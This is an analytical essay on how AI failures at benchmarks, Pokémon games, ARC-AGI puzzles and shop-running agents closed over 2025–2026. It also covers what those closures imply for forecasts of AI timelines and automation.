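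Humanity's First Exam has a milder rule, since one miss in 20 tries was enough for an original question. Even if each of the five models were right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, a question would have had a 64 percent chance of qualifying:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Choosing questions that earlier models failed can also exaggerate progress. The researchers chose these questions to target the weaknesses of particular models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a new model with different weaknesses will score higher even if it is no better overall. Comparing models that played no part in the selection is fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 16 answers right in 54.2 percent of families, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, did so in 83.4 percent. The figure was 49.7 percent for Fable 5.1 and 73.7 percent for Fable 5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol may share some of GPT-5.5's weaknesses, but that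 is unlikely to explain a gain of 29 points. The floor has risen quickly on this test, as the transient-gap reading predicts.

Training on known mistakes could also raise the scores. Developers see the viral posts about these mistakes and can train a model on hundreds of similar questions. Memorised answers can't explain the first results, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, keep 432 of them private, and tested 18 models that all came out before the test did. Practice with the same types of question might still explain them. Later scores will be harder to trust, especially on the 112 public questions.

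Google is already collecting replacements for solved questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. If designers keep replacing questions this way, scores could stay low for years while models improve, because any imperfect model will fail at something. Those low scores would look like the recurring failure that the persistent-limit reading predicts, even if failures were becoming much rarer.

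A better measure would be how many easy questions somebody has to write to find one that a given model misses. If that number rises from ten to ten thousand, the failures are disappearing, whatever the score on the latest collection. The paper on Humanity's First Exam doesn't give that number, but it shows that in the summer of 2026 the researchers could still find four variants that a model missed for 98 percent of their original questions, though they had seven models to test and needed only one to fail.

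### Ceiling and floor over thousands of steps

Occasional success is enough when something can check the answers. A model that proves a theorem on 20 percent of its tries has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and proof-checking software can discard the failures. This is one reason a model can produce new mathematics and still miscount mugs.

An agent running a shop usually has no such checker, and it can't take back an email to a supplier. If every error ended the run, an agent that is right on 97 percent of steps would have almost no chance of finishing 1,000 steps. To have an even chance of finishing, it could make only about one error in 1,400 steps.

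Few errors are fatal in practice, because an agent can notice and fix them. An agent that gets 97 percent of steps right would make about 30 errors in 1,000 steps, and it would have to fix nearly 98 percent of them to have an even chance of finishing with none left. The early shop agents often failed to make such repairs, letting a small misunderstanding about a delivery grow into a lasting breakdown.

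It also matters whether errors repeat. Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of situation that recur over 2,000 steps, and a model is right 99 percent of the time. If its errors are random, it will make about 20 per run. If instead it always fails in 1 percent of situations and never in the rest, it will do about 82 percent of such jobs perfectly, however long they last, and fail the other 18 percent every time. Asking it again won't help with the jobs it fails, but an owner can find them in a trial run and assign them to a person or another tool.

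Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are of this repeating kind, at least on single questions. Long tasks may be different, because Kelly and colleagues cite research that found agents' consistency between runs has improved more slowly than their average accuracy on tests. Their exam also bars tools, whereas an agent can often zoom in on a picture or count with a program. The model's floor in real work could therefore be higher or lower than its score on this exam.

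## What the closures imply for timelines

When Claude got stuck in an early cave of Pokémon Red in March 2025, some viewers took it as evidence about AI as a whole. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* concluded that models lacked "executive function", the ability to set goals, rank them and stay focused on them. An essay in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 3, 2025*, on the forum The Motte, asked how anyone could expect a model that can't play a basic game to do regular office work. Claude finished the game 14 months later, and people disagree about whether that should shorten timelines.

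### The argument from temporary gaps

Those who think it should usually reason like this:

1. The failures that people pointed to in 2024 and 2025 closed within a few model generations.
2. General improvement in the models closed them, not special help or training for the test.
3. The failures that remain are of the same kind.
4. Such failures are therefore weak evidence for long timelines.

The gaps in Pokémon and the visual puzzles closed quickly when measured in months, though not when measured in model generations. Opus 4.7 won Pokémon Red about 15 months after the stream began, but it was at least Anthropic's eighth release since 3.7 Sonnet. Conclusions about particular models became outdated even sooner. Early in 2026, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reported that many findings of an essay written two months before no longer applied. Of the real shops, however, only the office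 shop has become mostly profitable.

The models of autumn 2026 scored up to 81.2 percent on hidden games with the same minimal harness for every model, so strategies built into a harness by people can't explain their scores. In the spring, there was still good reason to doubt that the models deserved the credit. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, because the strategy had come from the people who built the harness and didn't work on the second game.

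Training for the test is harder to rule out. Early chatbots often claimed that "strawberry" contains two r's. Later ones got it right, but the Motte essay raises the possibility that developers had just patched that question. According to the essay, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, showed that such errors return when the format changes. The high scores on Humanity's First Exam rule out patches to single questions, but not practice with similar ones.

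The weakest premise is that the remaining failures are of the same kind as those already fixed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the blog's ten January predictions for the end of the year. One, given an 80 percent chance, was that AI would play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness provided. The post counts that as achieved by August. Another, also given 80 percent, was that AI could organise a birthday party for about twenty guests. That was still unclear, since the parts all seemed to be available but nobody had documented a party that AI had organised from start to finish.

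Planning a wedding with 100 guests, which the author had given a 20 percent chance, was clearly far off. The author expects poor reliability and judgement to seriously harm a project of that size. Planning a wedding is more like running a shop than solving a grid puzzle, because suppliers may let the planner down and some mistakes can't be undone.

Still, what looks like one missing ability may be several ordinary weaknesses. In 2025, a commenter on Bradshaw's essay objected that it conflated memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that Claude's executive function might already be at a human level while its visual memory was worse than a six-year-old's. Later events partly support this view. Better notes got Opus 4.5 past its predecessors' obstacles, and better vision got Opus 4.7 through the last cave.

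The shopkeeping agents' poor judgement may likewise be three separate problems, namely gullibility, forgetting policies and a tendency to wait for instructions, but nobody has shown this yet.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would remove one reason to expect long timelines but give no reason to expect short ones. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam. He also expects it to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

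Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, expects superintelligence in 2027. He thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data to learn will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates AI research. He and Erdil mainly disagree about whether AI could greatly speed up its own development with a fixed stock of chips, which no result in Pokémon would settle. Erdil puts the chance of such a speedup over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent.

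### The argument from a lasting limit

The opposing argument starts from the same tests:

1. After models passed each test, another appeared that people found easy and models did not.
2. This pattern shows that models lack a general ability, such as learning on the job or dependable judgement.
3. Most work requires that ability.
4. AI is therefore still far from doing most work.

New tests kept appearing, partly because designers looked for tasks that current models fail. In April 2025, the essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of deep weakness. A commenter replied that low scores a few weeks after such a test's release are very weak evidence. The author answered that a model that generalises well should solve new puzzles whether it was released before or after the test.

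That answer is right about the models of April 2025, which could not solve the puzzles, but it doesn't address how long the weakness would last. Another commenter suggested that models might start to "grok" the puzzles within a generation or two and jump to very high scores. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent. According to the essay, a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI and several years without one would show slow progress, so by that standard progress was not slow.

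François Chollet, whose tests provide much of the evidence for this argument, doesn't describe the limit as permanent. The Decoder reports that he defines general intelligence as the ability to solve any new task independently. He expects a true AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 eventually, because ordinary people can. By his definition, a model that needs separate preparation for each task isn't general, however many tasks its developers have prepared it for.

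One participant in the Motte thread objected that people also go to school. Timelines depend on whether developers can prepare a model for a job in advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that they can't automate "even a single job" by building in a fixed set of skills. If he is right, a model that passes every exam but doesn't learn at work will fall short in most occupations.

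The best reply to the argument that models lack one general ability is that each new test has been closed sooner after its launch. The three ARC-AGI tests lasted about five years, 13 months and less than six months. If models lacked an ability that all three required, each test should have lasted about as long as the one before. It would also be odd if the ability was missing in March 2026 and three developers had found it, or a good substitute, by November.

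AI agents stop failing this quickly only at certain kinds of task. Developers can train a model on a puzzle with fixed rules and a score, and the model can often check its own attempts. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that its milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. In that review, mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, games were somewhat ahead, and logistics was roughly on schedule.

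A small collection of public predictions supports the same conclusion. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the twelve predictions it follows. Only one came true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were much broader, such as agents joining the workforce in 2025 and radiologists becoming obsolete. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so the failures partly reflect who made them.

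### Whether the missing ability means a long wait

Patel's change of mind shows where the lasting-limit argument is most open to doubt. In December 2025 he expected AGI in "the next decade or two" and blamed the slow spread of AI through companies on what models couldn't do. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

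Patel changed his view of how long models would lack the ability to learn on the job. AI had advanced very quickly on mathematical problems with checkable answers, and Patel thinks AI research contains many problems of that kind. A laboratory can measure whether a new recipe makes training more efficient, and can use it without knowing why it works. Models that are good only at well-defined problems might therefore discover how to build models that learn on the job.

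There is some evidence for this. Patel cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But AI should help most with well-defined tasks, so progress on everything else may have sped up much less.

Mathematics shows that a missing ability can limit AI less than people expected. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open new fields. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, without being able to do either.

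Erdil had argued against this kind of shortcut in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He wrote that describing a researcher's job as writing code and interpreting results leaves out its messy details, so automating the job shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit progress. He conceded that these arguments were "not very strong" and gave the shortcut about a 10 percent chance over the next decade. His late 2026 estimate is at least as high, over only three years.

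Learning on the job may also be an engineering problem. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes current systems' difficulty learning after release as one of the biggest limits on their usefulness. It suggests much larger context windows as a possible solution, and considers what might happen if a model could take in ten billion tokens, about ten thousand times today's one million. The best models can already work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it. But storing more text won't help unless the model uses it, as Luna showed when it forgot the attendance policy at the San Francisco store.

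Some AI workers could probably also do without the missing ability. A friend of Bradshaw's guessed in 2025 that Claude would have got about ten times further in Pokémon with a little human guidance once an hour. The friend concluded that a company could have one employee watch ten poor agents, which might still eliminate nine jobs out of ten. If so, a lasting weakness could delay full automation for years without delaying most of its effect on employment. However, the ratio of ten is a guess, and the shops show that supervision can take a lot of staff time.

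Cost may limit the use of AI even after it can do a task. Erdil cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, because evolution has had so long to improve the human brain at them. In 2025 he estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that require an agent. In Pokémon they were slower than children. If this pattern continues, AI may cost about as much as a person in the last jobs it learns to do.

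Planned Obsolescence's author makes a more favourable comparison, based on computing instead of hours. Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours. The author puts a child's brain at about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model at about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. A model would have to process

10^15 / (4 × 10^11) = 2,500 tokens per second

to use as much computing as the child. Fable almost certainly averaged far less, so by this measure it was more efficient. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and Fable already knew the story, so the comparison exaggerates how efficiently it learned.

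### How the forecasts turned out

Few people recorded a forecast for these failures, but some did for Pokémon. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025. At one point, its five forecasters gave a median date of 13 July 2025 and a 4.9 percent chance that it would happen after 2025. Later that year, when eight people had taken part, Metaculus showed an estimate beyond 31 December. Claude beat the game in May 2026, about ten months after the earlier median.

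Five forecasters are a very small sample, and their information may have been biased. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* accepts part of the blame, having regularly posted updates and impressions for them. According to the same discussion, the 2026 forecasters did well, and from February onwards they mostly expected a win in May or June. Their task was easier, though, because Opus 4.5 had already reached the last cave by then, which left one known obstacle instead of a whole game.

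The wording of the question affected the forecast's accuracy at least as much as the forecasters' skill did. The crowd's forecast for Claude was ten months too early. If the question had been about any language model, the same forecast would have been ten weeks too late, because Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025 with a more helpful harness.

The Motte essay's forecast held up better than its argument. Its author gave less than a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2025, an AI would play Pokémon like a child and do equally well at similar games, and none did. But the author treated the weaknesses in Claude's play as strong evidence that AGI was a long way off, and those weaknesses shrank a great deal in the following year.

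By contrast, most forecasts about AI in general underestimated progress. Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table adds the Metaculus question to some of Todd's examples. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest programming problems.

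| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours of human work | reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
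| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus: Claude finishes its first Pokémon game | July 2025 | May 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had put the chance of a solution of that kind by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Todd reports that Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

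Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. On a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20, although it looks much smaller on a chart.

Extrapolating from the early ARC-AGI-2 scores would have underestimated progress. The April 2025 essay described the GPT models' scores as almost flat, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's models had gone from 0.8 to 4 percent in about a year. Another fivefold rise would have given 20 percent by April 2026. Most people would have considered that a bold forecast, but GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent that month.

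Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is easier to interpret in odds, the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed. With the standard harness, the record rose from 0.5 to 7.8 percent between March and July 2026, then to 62.7 percent by September. The first rise multiplied the odds by about 17 and the second by about 20. In percentage points, the gains were about 7 and 55, which could make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough.

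Some forecasts were too fast. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the scenario's 2027 events would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push these dates back unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

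The forecasting errors partly fit the view that bounded tasks close first. Forecasters greatly underestimated the pace of progress in contest programming and mathematics, but overestimated it for Claude's long game and for agents joining the workforce. Revenue fits less well, because it also beat expectations even though it comes from customers paying for real work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, so this spending has not come with the broad replacement of workers that transformative AI would bring.

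### What a closure rate can add to an estimate

A closure rate is most useful for forecasting the next test of the same kind. Even then, counting only the failures that have closed underestimates the wait. Claude's Pokémon failure closed after about 15 months, ARC-AGI-2 after 13, ARC-AGI-3 after five and the office shop's losses after about nine, an average of 10.5 months. But models have still not reached Andon Labs' target for a good shopkeeper after 13 months, made a staffed store profitable after eight, or started a profitable business from nothing after about five.

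If every failure has the same constant chance of closing each month, the average wait is the total time spent failing divided by the number of closures:

(42 + 26) / 4 = 17 months.

Adding a single old test, ARC-AGI-1, which lasted about 61 months, raises the estimate by half, to 26 months. Because one test can change it this much, the estimate shows little more than that similar failures tend to last a year or two.

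Transformative AI requires all the important failures to close, so the slowest one sets the date. Suppose that *n* independent failures remain and each takes 17 months on average. The expected wait for the last one is

17 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) months.

If all the failures close at a similar rate, ten would take about four years to close and a hundred a little over seven. The number of failures matters much less than the assumption of a similar rate, because a single ability that takes twenty years would put full automation at least twenty years away, however fast the others close. We can't tell from the games and puzzles whether such an ability exists, because their designers chose tasks that fit on a screen and have a clear result.

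Erdil raised this difficulty in 2025, when he asked which trend a forecaster should extend. No benchmark measures whether AI can do remote work in general, so he used revenue instead. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that they could do remotely. Revenue at the chip maker NVIDIA would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, but would take centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars each year. Erdil settled between the two, with a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do remote work. Forecasters face the same choice between two curves when they extend the simulated shop's records.

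How far the closures should shift a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to full automation of remote work within ten years, as Erdil did in 2025, and thinks the games and puzzles would very probably (90 percent) fall quickly in that case. If this person also thinks they would probably fall quickly even in a world of slow automation, say with 80 percent probability, then seeing them fall raises the 30 percent only to

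(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33 percent.

Someone who took the failures as signs of a deep limit, and gave quick closure only a 20 percent chance in the slow world, should move from 30 to about 66 percent. The closures should therefore change the minds of people who relied on the failures as evidence, but barely affect people like Erdil, whose long timelines rest on computing power and the economy. No one should repeat the calculation for each new win, because the wins are not independent evidence: one improvement in vision or memory can help a model in several games at once.

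Planned Obsolescence found that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but says this need not "mechanically increase" the probability of much larger events, such as AI taking over AI research. By the same reasoning, most forecasters would now learn very little from an AI beating another video game. They would learn more from one that planned a 100-guest wedding from the first email to the last invoice, because many people who expect long timelines would have bet against it.
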